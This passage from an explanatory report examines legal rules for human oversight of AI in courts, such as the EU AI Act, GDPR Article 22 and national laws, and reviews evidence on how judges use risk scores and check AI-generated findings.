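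Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no EU provision before Article 14 that named a psychological bias. They also point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although psychological research suggests that the bias has causes on both sides. It depends partly on the design of the screen, which the provider controls, and partly on workload, tiredness, training and accountability, over which the court has more influence. They argue that courts and other deployers must also address automation bias as far as they control the causes, because the competence and training that Article 26 requires would otherwise leave out a risk that Article 14 treats as important.

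If that reading is right, a court that gives a judge 80 AI-checked files in a morning could be breaching its duties even if the screen displays a clear warning. No court has had to decide this, because neither article applies yet.

### When the rules apply to courts

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a week before that date. The preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Courts come under Annex III, so their new date is December 2, 2027. The later date of August 2, 2028 is for AI in products such as medical devices.

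A provider that lawfully supplied at least one copy of a system before December 2, 2027 can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The European Union set a final deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If courts count as public authorities here, a fact-finding tool that first reached a court in November 2027 could operate for more than two and a half years without complying with Article 14.

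A few provisions already apply, including the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling, which took effect on February 2, 2025. A duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI took effect the same day, but the Omnibus weakened it. They must now take measures that help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A court could arguably comply by offering an optional course, even if some of its judges never attend.

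### Other laws on automated rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate 2016 directive has a comparable rule for criminal cases, which the GDPR does not cover.

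A judge's signature on a ruling may not be enough to satisfy Article 22, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when a person formally grants or refuses the loan. Similarly, if a civil judge nearly always adopts a program's findings, a losing party might argue that the program made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules does not guarantee compliance with Article 22.

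France has a stricter rule for court decisions that involve assessing a person's behaviour. Article 47 of its Data Protection Act prohibits basing them on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The provision does not contain the word "solely", so the ban applies even when a judge is involved. It would plainly rule out a detention order that relied on a personality score. It is less clear whether a judge may read such a score and then justify detention on other grounds. Debt claims and most contract disputes fall outside the ban because they don't involve assessing anyone's behaviour.

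Italy's Law 132 of 2025 took effect on October 10, 2025. Under Article 15, only a judge may interpret and apply the law, assess facts and evidence, and make orders, whatever technology is used. Until the AI Act fully applies, the Ministry of Justice must authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts. This prevents individual judges from adopting tools casually, but it also gives the executive a say in how courts work.

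In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court of China issued opinions on AI, which are instructions to the courts rather than a statute. They forbid AI to replace judges, however far the technology advances, and allow its results to serve only as a reference. Judges may decline AI assistance or stop using a tool at any time. But the opinions also encourage software that warns court managers when a ruling deviates from similar cases. Judges may hesitate to ignore an AI recommendation if a supervisor will receive an alert.

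The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, which must seek to ensure that AI is not used to undermine judicial independence or access to justice. They must also give people enough information to contest decisions that AI has substantially informed. Each state chooses its own measures, and the convention has no rule about who must decide a case.

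Several American states regulate pretrial risk scores by making them open to inspection. California requires pretrial agencies to test their tools at least every three years and publish the results along with the weight of each factor. New York also requires regular testing, and the underlying data must be available on request with names removed. In Idaho, the public may inspect the records behind a tool, defendants may review the calculation of their own score, and developers cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. These statutes help defence lawyers show that a score is wrong, but they don't specify how judges should weigh it.

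| Law | Forbids | Requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Crime prediction based solely on profiling | Systems that people can effectively oversee; competent overseers | Regulators and fines, without interfering in judging |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions, with exceptions | A person's intervention and a chance to contest | Legal action; regulators do not supervise courts' judicial work |
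| France, Article 47 | Basing certain rulings on personality profiles | Nothing further | No penalty in the article |
| Italy, Article 15 | Leaving legal or factual decisions to AI | Ministry authorisation, for now | No penalty in the article |
| China, 2022 opinions | AI replacing judges | Freedom to refuse AI help | Supervision within the courts |
| Council of Europe convention | No specific court use | Protection of judicial independence; means to contest | Reports to a conference of member states |
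| California, New York, Idaho | Trade-secret claims (Idaho); discriminatory tools (New York) | Testing or disclosure | Mainly public and defence scrutiny |

The laws that most clearly require a human to decide have the weakest means of checking whether one did. Under the AI Act, a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies, and no regulator may interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. That limit is justified because a government agency that could punish judges for agreeing with a program too often could also use that power against judges whose rulings it disliked. The usual remedy is therefore an appeal, but a party can hardly appeal against a tool's influence without knowing that the judge used it.

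### Whether a duty of oversight gives false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued from the available research that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising which recommendations are wrong. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty tools. For example, a ministry can answer any complaint about a risk score by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. If the judge then follows a bad score, the public blames the judge, and neither the vendor nor the ministry has to fix the tool.

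Laux and Ruschemeier show that a provider might treat its duty under Article 14 as a notification requirement and display a sentence about automation bias that users soon stop reading. Proving that the measure had failed would also be hard, because a single ruling cannot reveal over-reliance and a controlled comparison is too slow and expensive for most lawsuits. Laux and Ruschemeier expect a court would have to rely on psychologists to review the working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps to see how long each decision took.

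They find another weakness in the exemptions. Article 6(3) exempts tools that supposedly do not influence the outcome, and lets the provider assess this itself. But automation bias can give a tool influence that its provider never intended. For example, a judge may treat a list of departures from past decisions as a list of mistakes. Once the provider classifies the tool as exempt, Article 14 does not apply, so nobody has to warn the judge about this risk.

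Defenders of the duty can reply that Article 14 demands *effective* oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves prefer this reading, under which a warning that changes nothing would not be enough. They want technical standards to refer to current research, and suggest that testing specific oversight arrangements for automation bias might be the best safeguard, though they doubt that legislators would accept the cost for every system. The Act also requires providers to meet standards for data quality, accuracy and record-keeping, so oversight is not its only safeguard. Green's pessimism about people's abilities may not apply to every task. The Los Angeles law students caught most of the program's mistakes, though in easier conditions than court staff have.

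Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and a democratic body would then approve or reject the plan. This is more demanding than the AI Act, which lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. It would also delay useful tools. If a program catches inflated debt claims that busy staff overlook, for example, debtors would keep paying too much while the agency collected its evidence.

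An experiment could settle much of the disagreement about people's ability to catch a program's errors. Researchers would need case files on which careful readers agree, and would plant errors in the program's output. Some judges would decide without the program, some with an ordinary version, and some with a version that has the safeguards the provider offers as compliance with Article 14. If the safeguards reduced the number of wrong recommendations that judges accepted, without making them reject many more correct ones, the duty would be useful. If the safeguards made no difference, Green would be right about that tool. The judges would also need realistic caseloads, because a safeguard that works when they have ten minutes per file may fail when they have four.

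Counting the correct recommendations that judges reject is also important. Laux and Ruschemeier note that Article 14 mentions only the danger of trusting a machine too much, which could encourage providers to design systems that promote distrust. A judge who overrides a correct recommendation to release someone keeps that person in jail needlessly, as does a judge who follows a wrong recommendation to detain.

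Such an experiment works for questions like the date of a payment. It can't show whether a three-year sentence was right because, as Laux and Ruschemeier observe, only another legal procedure can test a legal outcome. It also wouldn't settle the claim about legitimacy. Researchers would have to study how governments choose tools and whether officials approved systems with known faults because a judge would review the output. Procurement records and interviews could provide some of that evidence.

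### The claimed right to a human judge

In her 2025 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Satterthwaite defended a right to a human judge that would belong to the litigant. She bases it on Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which entitles everyone to a fair hearing by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. In her view, a state that replaced judges with software would violate the covenant, even if the software made fewer mistakes.

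A special rapporteur's report is influential but does not bind states, and the covenant does not mention human judges because its drafters in the 1960s had no reason to. Satterthwaite's supporters can argue that the drafters assumed judges would be human, so words such as "independent" and "impartial" describe qualities of a person. Opponents can argue that the covenant protects those qualities in any decision-maker, so a machine that had them would satisfy it. No international court has had to choose between these readings.

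Even if the right exists, people might be able to waive it. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that parties can give up a court hearing by agreeing to private arbitration, as long as they do so freely. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), it held that a speed skater had not freely accepted arbitration, because she could not compete professionally without it. The same reasoning would permit Vos's idea of machine decisions by informed consent. But a court could not offer a choice between a program's ruling today and a judge in three years if the delay left people with no real alternative.

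The right would also need a definition of what the judge must do. If a signature were enough, the right would do little for a losing party whose judge adopted a program's draft without reading it. If the judge had to actually consider the case, the party would need a way to show that the judge had not done so. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, which could show that a judge approved a finding after eight seconds without opening any of the pages it cited. But many legal systems keep judges' deliberations secret to protect their independence, and judges could reasonably object that a log of everything they read, and for how long, violates that secrecy.

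## How judges weigh algorithmic risk scores

A law that leaves the ruling to a human judge helps only if the judge uses the program's output well. Researchers can test this for risk scores by comparing the predictions with later events, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Nearly all of their evidence comes from the United States. Several of the studies date from 2018 and 2019, but most scores in use still rely on the same simple statistics.

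### From the criminal record to the ruling

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a hearing after an arrest and decides on what terms the person may go free until trial. The main choice is between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, a sum that the person must deposit before leaving jail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers ran a field trial there of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how a score reached the judge:

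1. Court employees searched online records for nine facts: the person's age; whether the current charge was violent; whether another charge was pending; earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent offences; any earlier sentence to jail or prison; and missed court dates in the last two years and before that. Race and sex played no part.
2. Fixed weights turned these facts into three results. Two were scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence. The other was a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence.
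3. A set of rules combined the three results with other considerations, such as the type of charge, to produce a recommendation of a signature bond or one of three levels of cash bail.
4. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

The rules in step 3 set the cut-off between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, who analysed the same trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), explain that these rules take account of a county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. Two people with identical scores could therefore receive different recommendations in neighbouring counties. A judge can accept every number on the printout and still reject a recommendation of cash bail because they think the risk is too small to justify it.

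A judge who departs from the PSA's recommendation may simply be following the law, because Wisconsin requires judges to consider ties to the community as well as risk. For example, the printout might recommend cash bail for a 23-year-old who has missed two court dates. The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and may hear from the defence lawyer that the man has a job and family in the county, and from the prosecutor about details of his record. The judge can also discount a date he missed because he was in hospital, which the PSA still counts.

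COMPAS scores are harder to trace in this way because much of the calculation is secret. American courts have used COMPAS both before trial and at sentencing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use at sentencing, with warnings, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Both tools resemble the Level of Service Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1990s that is still among the most widely used instruments for sentencing and probation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one tool in use in this field that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that complex models add little when the inputs are a few facts such as age and criminal history, and that courts may also dislike how opaque these models are.

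### What a flag means for one defendant

In a 2021 review of American pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released on a signature bond, and a tool flags 60% of those 300 and 30% of the other 700 as high risk.

| | Would miss court | Would appear | Total | Share who would miss court |
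|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 210 | 390 | 46% |
| Not flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 | 20% |
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

The flag is informative, since flagged people are more than twice as likely to miss court as the others. The tool's AUC is 0.65, counting two people with the same label as half a correct ranking. Yet it classifies only 670 people correctly, while a clerk who predicted that everyone would appear would be right about 700.

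A judge who knows nothing else about a flagged defendant should raise the estimated risk of missing court from 30% to 46%. Even then, the defendant is more likely to appear than to miss court. Of the 300 people who would miss court, 120 have no flag, so the absence of a flag does not guarantee that a defendant will appear.

The judge can adjust the estimate again for facts the tool has no data on, such as the stay in hospital. The missed court dates are not a reason to raise it further, because the score already includes them. A judge who thinks "high risk, and he has also missed court twice" is double-counting the missed dates.

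A high score also doesn't show that bail would help. The PSA predicts what people will do if released on a signature bond, and some of those who would miss court would also miss it after paying bail. Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of the people in the Dane County data would appear whatever the judge decided, and 20% would miss court even with bail above $1,000. The remaining 13% would miss court on a signature bond but appear under some amount of bail. These estimates assume that the recorded facts capture everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, which is doubtful. If they are roughly right, bail would make no difference to most of the people who would miss court on a signature bond.

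The meaning of a flag also depends on how common the outcome is. In the Dane County data, about 6% of cases led to a new violent offence. If a tool flagged 60% of the people who committed one and 30% of everyone else, only about 11% of those it labelled "high risk of violence" would go on to commit a violent offence. The label would be wrong about the rest, although flagged people would still be more dangerous on average than people who weren't flagged.

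The AUC depends only on how the tool ranks people, so it does not measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual outcomes. Suppose a second county adopts the tool from the example, and only 150 of its 1,000 defendants would miss court. With the same flagging rates, the AUC is still 0.65, but the share of flagged people who miss court falls from 46% to 26%. A judge who relied on the 46% figure would overestimate the risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few studies report calibration, so many judges cannot know what probability a label stands for in their own court.

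Evidence on sentencing tools is more uneven. A 2022 systematic review of nine instruments found AUC values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Most studies measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend partly on how heavily the police patrol an area. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because the court itself records them.

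The example also helps explain the long dispute over COMPAS and race. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (now Equivant), which owned COMPAS, responded that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. It is reasonable to want a tool to have equal error rates across groups, and also to want a score to mean the same probability in each group, but a tool can rarely do both. Suppose that in a second group of 1,000 people, 500 would miss court, and the tool again flags 60% of them and 30% of the others. The error rates are the same in both groups, but 67% of flagged people in the second group would miss court, compared with 46% in the first. If the developers adjusted the tool so that a flag meant the same probability in both groups, the error rates would differ.

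A judge cannot fix this by scrutinising one defendant's score. Treating a flag as weaker for one race to correct for it would also be wrong, since that would make race a factor in the decision. But a judge can ask which kind of fairness the testers checked. The 2021 review found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups in most of the 11 studies it covered, but worse for defendants of colour in three. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that those studies mostly tested whether a score meant the same thing for each group, and that comparing error rates might have produced a different result.

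### Why overrides are hard to grade

When a judge jails someone, researchers can't observe how that person would have behaved if released. They call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe. It also limits what judges can learn from experience, since they hear about releases that went wrong but can't find out which of the people they jailed would have behaved well.

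Researchers cannot assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. A judge may have jailed someone because of a threat described in the police report, which the score does not include. If that person is more dangerous than released people with the same score, comparing them would make the judge look too strict.

Judges also pursue lawful aims other than reducing risk. Some American states tell judges at bail hearings to consider the danger of new offences, while others tell them to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court. At sentencing, a long term for a serious crime can look like a mistake to someone who assesses it only as a prediction of reoffending.

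In their 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both difficulties. They chose bail cases in which the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. The court assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore compare defendants jailed by a strict judge with similar defendants released by a lenient one. For defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges, they repeated their calculations under different assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

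The Dane County researchers used chance in another way. If the last digit of a case number was even, the judge received the PSA printout, and if it was odd, the judge did not. The two groups of cases should therefore contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge either gives these people a signature bond or needlessly sets bail for them, so:

change in needless bail = − (change in signature bonds followed by good behaviour)

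Researchers cannot observe needless bail directly, so they infer changes in it from the share of cases that ended in a signature bond and no new offence. That share was 52.4% (494 of 943) without the PSA and 53.1% (503 of 948) with it, so needless bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new offence also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. Together, the two kinds of error fell by less than two points, which could easily be chance.

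This method compares decisions made with and without the tool but does not give the judge's total error rate. It also counts all needless bail the same, whether the person paid it within an hour or stayed in jail for weeks.

### One judge in Dane County

The Dane County trial was the first randomised field trial of a risk score. Its published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the enrolled cases, and are interim because they use one year of follow-up. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that only one judge took part.

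The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published show that judges agreed with the recommendation in about 76% of cases when they had seen it and 70% when they had not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give the 70% figure as the rate at which judges followed the recommendations.

| | Recommendation not shown | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
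| PSA recommended bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The recommendation thus had some influence, but far less than a figure of 70% or 76% suggests, because most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Even with the printout, the judge rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail, but only 11% of those for a signature bond.

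Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. A simple calculation from the counts for new offences gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The researchers also found no evidence that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

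The average also hides two opposite changes in how often the judge set bail. Where the PSA recommended bail, the judge set it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, the rate fell from 15% to 11%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate stayed at about 25%. Seeing the printout probably led the judge to require bail from some defendants who would otherwise have avoided it, and to spare others.

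Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men it classed as risky. It appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes, but made no clear difference by race. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so the final data could change this result.

The PSA was harsher than the judge, so the county would probably not have done better to follow it automatically. Doing so would have meant more needless bail, and how much that matters depends on how a court weighs different mistakes. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that the judge alone was preferable if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent offences, the judge was preferable even if needless bail is only about a third as bad as the offence. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found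 none at which the evidence favoured the PSA alone. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open LLM, and had it make the decisions. It was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this result does not show how a current model would perform.

The trial may have understated the PSA's influence. Raji and Liu argue that people try to be consistent, so a judge who receives a score in only half of the cases may pay little attention to it to treat everyone alike. The judge may also learn from the printouts which facts count and apply that lesson in cases without a printout. Either habit would make decisions with and without scores more similar and hide part of the tool's effect. A judge might rely on the score more in a county where every file came with one.

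Imai and colleagues looked for influence from one case to the next by testing whether the judge decided differently after a hearing day with many printouts, and found none. But their simulations showed that the test could reliably detect only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test would also miss a steady habit of ignoring the scores, because that habit would be the same every day. A better trial would include many judges and vary how often each one sees a score.

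### Judges who beat the tool and judges who do not

In a 2025 study, Angelova and colleagues examined 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Some judges predicted misconduct better than the algorithm, and others did worse. The court assigned cases at random, so the difference was unlikely to come from some judges having easier cases.

The researchers then collected details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state. These details helped to predict the decisions of the better judges, who were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did not predict misconduct particularly well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that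 the sample is small. Still, the results suggest that extra information improves an override only if the judge can tell which details matter.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' study, judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants at every level of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

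The researchers estimated that releasing people according to their machine-learning model could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures come from a simulation in which the model makes every decision, so they do not show what would happen if the same judges received its predictions as advice. The model was also more sophisticated than the scores most courts use. In 2024, Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but it was unclear whether replacing all their decisions would.

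The Kleinberg and Dane County studies may therefore both be right. The Kleinberg study compared many judges with a purpose-built model, while the Dane County study compared a single judge with a simple points system and a local set of rules. Whether a tool does better than a judge can depend on which tool and which judge are compared.

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that identifies low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac reported in 2024 that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence declined over time. The departures depended partly on the offender's age, marital status and employment, which were associated with more lenient sentences. Black offenders, however, received longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, which may reflect discrimination by judges.

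Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to divert offenders. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. This result is less certain than the finding about overrides, because Stevenson and Doleac had to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. It also doesn't settle whether judges were wrong to depart from the advice, since a judge who thinks a robbery deserves prison can accept the risk score and still reject diversion.

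Older research suggests that judges may weigh fewer facts than they believe. A 1975 study found that judges who claimed to consider many factors when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment on bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. So judges who don't follow an algorithm may be following the prosecutor, who is a party to the case, rather than carefully reviewing the whole file.

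### What laboratory experiments add

In a laboratory, researchers can avoid the selective-labels problem by using past cases in which everyone's outcome is known. But the participants are usually members of the public recruited online, who do not run a court or answer to anyone for their decisions.

In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen asked participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and showed only some of them an algorithm's risk estimates. Those who saw the estimates were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. They also made fewer false predictions of reoffending for both Black and white defendants, although the estimates affected predictions for the two groups differently when the risk was high. In another 2019 experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing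 an algorithm's advice.

These results differ from those from Dane County, perhaps because the humans had different information. Laboratory participants usually see much the same facts as the algorithm, so they have little to add. A judge also sees the police report and hears the lawyers, and this extra information can improve or worsen the decision.

A newer experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a warning about bias would help. The researchers asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the system's supposed racial bias. The researchers had invented the recommendations and the charts, and had made exactly half of the recommendations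 right.

Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. Participants would have been right only half the time if they had always followed the recommendations, so there was little sign that they did. The difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates averaged 27 percentage points without help, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts as well. Daish and colleagues conclude that explanations of bias made the decisions fairer.

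That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because participants made more decisions in the conditions that seemed fairer. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, so chance alone produces a gap, which is larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but the reported gaps are close to these figures, so the charts may have had little or no effect. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

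### Blind deference and routine disregard

The field studies provide little evidence that judges follow risk scores blindly, as critics fear they will. The Dane County judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for bail, and judges in Virginia paid less attention to their tool over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges do not seem to treat such tools as a mental shortcut. Supporters of risk scores have the opposite worry, that judges will ignore them and lose whatever benefit they offer.

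This should only partly reassure critics. A judge who often overrides recommendations can still defer to them in a few difficult cases. In Dane County, seeing a recommendation for bail made bail about eight percentage points more likely, and the PSA tended to recommend bail too readily. Some of those extra bail decisions may well have been over-reliance, even though the judge's overall record did not get measurably worse. The studies also concern short numerical scores and simple recommendations, so they cannot show how judges respond to a persuasive page of generated reasons.

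There is better evidence that judges often disregard the tools, but this is not always a problem. In Dane County, a judge who followed every recommendation would have imposed more needless bail. In Angelova and colleagues' study, following the algorithm more often would have improved the weaker judges' decisions but worsened those of the better judges, so a court that simply ordered its judges to override the algorithm less often would get mixed results.

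A 2019 review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending where courts and other agencies used risk tools. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the reductions may have had other causes, such as a reform introduced at the same time. The randomised trial avoids that problem but covers only one judge. Together, the review and the trial make a large effect in either direction unlikely for the tools tested so far.

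How often judges override a score is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it. Their reasons are a better one. It makes sense to override a score because the record wrongly lists a conviction, because the judge knows something relevant that the score leaves out, or because the law gives weight to something other than risk. It makes less sense to raise the risk estimate because of a missed court date that the score already counts, or to jail someone for an out-of-state address without evidence that people from other states are less likely to return to court.

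## How judges check AI findings and drafts against the case file

A finding about a case file is easier to check than a risk score, because the evidence for and against it is already in the file. Court rules generally require this check but contain little guidance on how to do it, so most of the detail comes from judges' descriptions of their own practice.

The fullest description comes from Louisiana, where Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, set out ten phases for handling an appeal with generative AI. Schlegel sits on a state court of appeal and presents the guide as one judge's evolving approach, without official status. Together with other judges' accounts, it suggests a review in six steps:

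1. Read the papers and form a first view without AI.
2. Read the output and test whether the program has grasped the dispute.
3. Open every passage that the output cites.
4. Look for what the output leaves out.
5. Check that each authority exists and says what the output claims.
6. Write the reasons.

Researchers have tested the first step on members of the public and the third on law students. There is little evidence on the other steps beyond judges' own experience, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence in a working court.

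### Forming a view before reading the output

In Schlegel's first phase, the judge works without AI, reading the briefs and the record, listing the errors that the appellant alleges, doing some preliminary legal research and considering whether the case suits AI. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Judges On AI*, describes a similar habit at a federal court in Colorado. She forms a preliminary view before she reads a law clerk's memo, and verifies what she needs to afterwards. AI output often comes at the same stage as the memo, in "the middle, not at either end".

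This order should reduce anchoring, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), members of the public in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty. In the first of two experiments, 150 people each read about three crimes, with seven witness statements per crime that all pointed the same way. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants saw the rating before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong ratings made people less accurate, particularly if they saw the rating first.

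The participants were not judges, and real witnesses rarely all point the same way. Forming a view first could also make a judge stubborn. A judge who has concluded that a claim is in time might dismiss a correct finding that it is late. But in an experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicting how defendants would behave before trial were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again. The benefits of that sequence outweighed any stubbornness it caused.

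Some software makes this order difficult. Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. They see its rating first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never have to state their own view. According to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, the officials disagree with the program 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend.

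Reading the papers first is more practical for a judge hearing an appeal than for one in a court that handles hundreds of debt claims a week.

### Testing whether the program has grasped the dispute

Schlegel next asks the program for a neutral bench memo, a case summary that staff would normally prepare for the judge. It should cover the facts, the arguments and the timeline, and draw no conclusions. He then questions the program about the case, asking for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling, the best reply to it, and any arguments a party raised for the first time on appeal. A judge who has already read the briefs will notice many of the wrong answers. Schlegel's chambers keep a record of the errors and the kinds of argument the program handles badly.

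The questions may give a judge too much confidence, however, because no study shows that a program that answers them well will also get the rest of the file right. The record of errors has a similar weakness, since it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

The method works best when the judge already knows the subject. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes interviews in October and November 2025 with 13 American judges who were early adopters of AI. Several compared AI to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Dominguez Braswell likewise treats a task as high-risk if she knows little about the subject. But she also uses AI to prepare for technical witnesses, such as specialists in digital forensics, whose field she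 presumably knows less well. To limit the risk, she asks only for background and leaves the disputed questions to the witness, who can correct a misunderstanding in court.

### What the Los Angeles audit found

The best evidence on checking an AI finding comes from the Los Angeles study of the Default Assistant. It began with an audit of the court's work without the tool. Worledge and colleagues collected 188 cases in which the court had granted a debt buyer judgment by default. Law students, whom a practising lawyer had trained, checked every file against seven requirements and took 14.1 minutes per file on average. They found that:

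- 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have barred judgment, such as a claim filed too late;
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount of the judgment;
- 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected first, such as an address without supporting evidence.

The audit included a random sample of more than 90 requests for judgment. Six had a defect that should have barred judgment, but the court had not rejected any requests on these grounds. Debtors respond to only 6% of debt collection cases in this court, so usually nobody on the other side can point out a mistake.

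The researchers designed the Default Assistant so that staff could check its findings quickly. The software first locates the supporting quotations in the file, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". Other systems write the answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and search for support later. Slobodkin and colleagues found in 2024 that selecting the evidence first produced fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together.

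### The trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues then tested whether people check files better with the program. A research attorney from the court helped design 80 minutes of training for 66 law students. The researchers randomly assigned the students to two rooms, and only one group saw the program's findings, with quotations that linked to the highlighted page.

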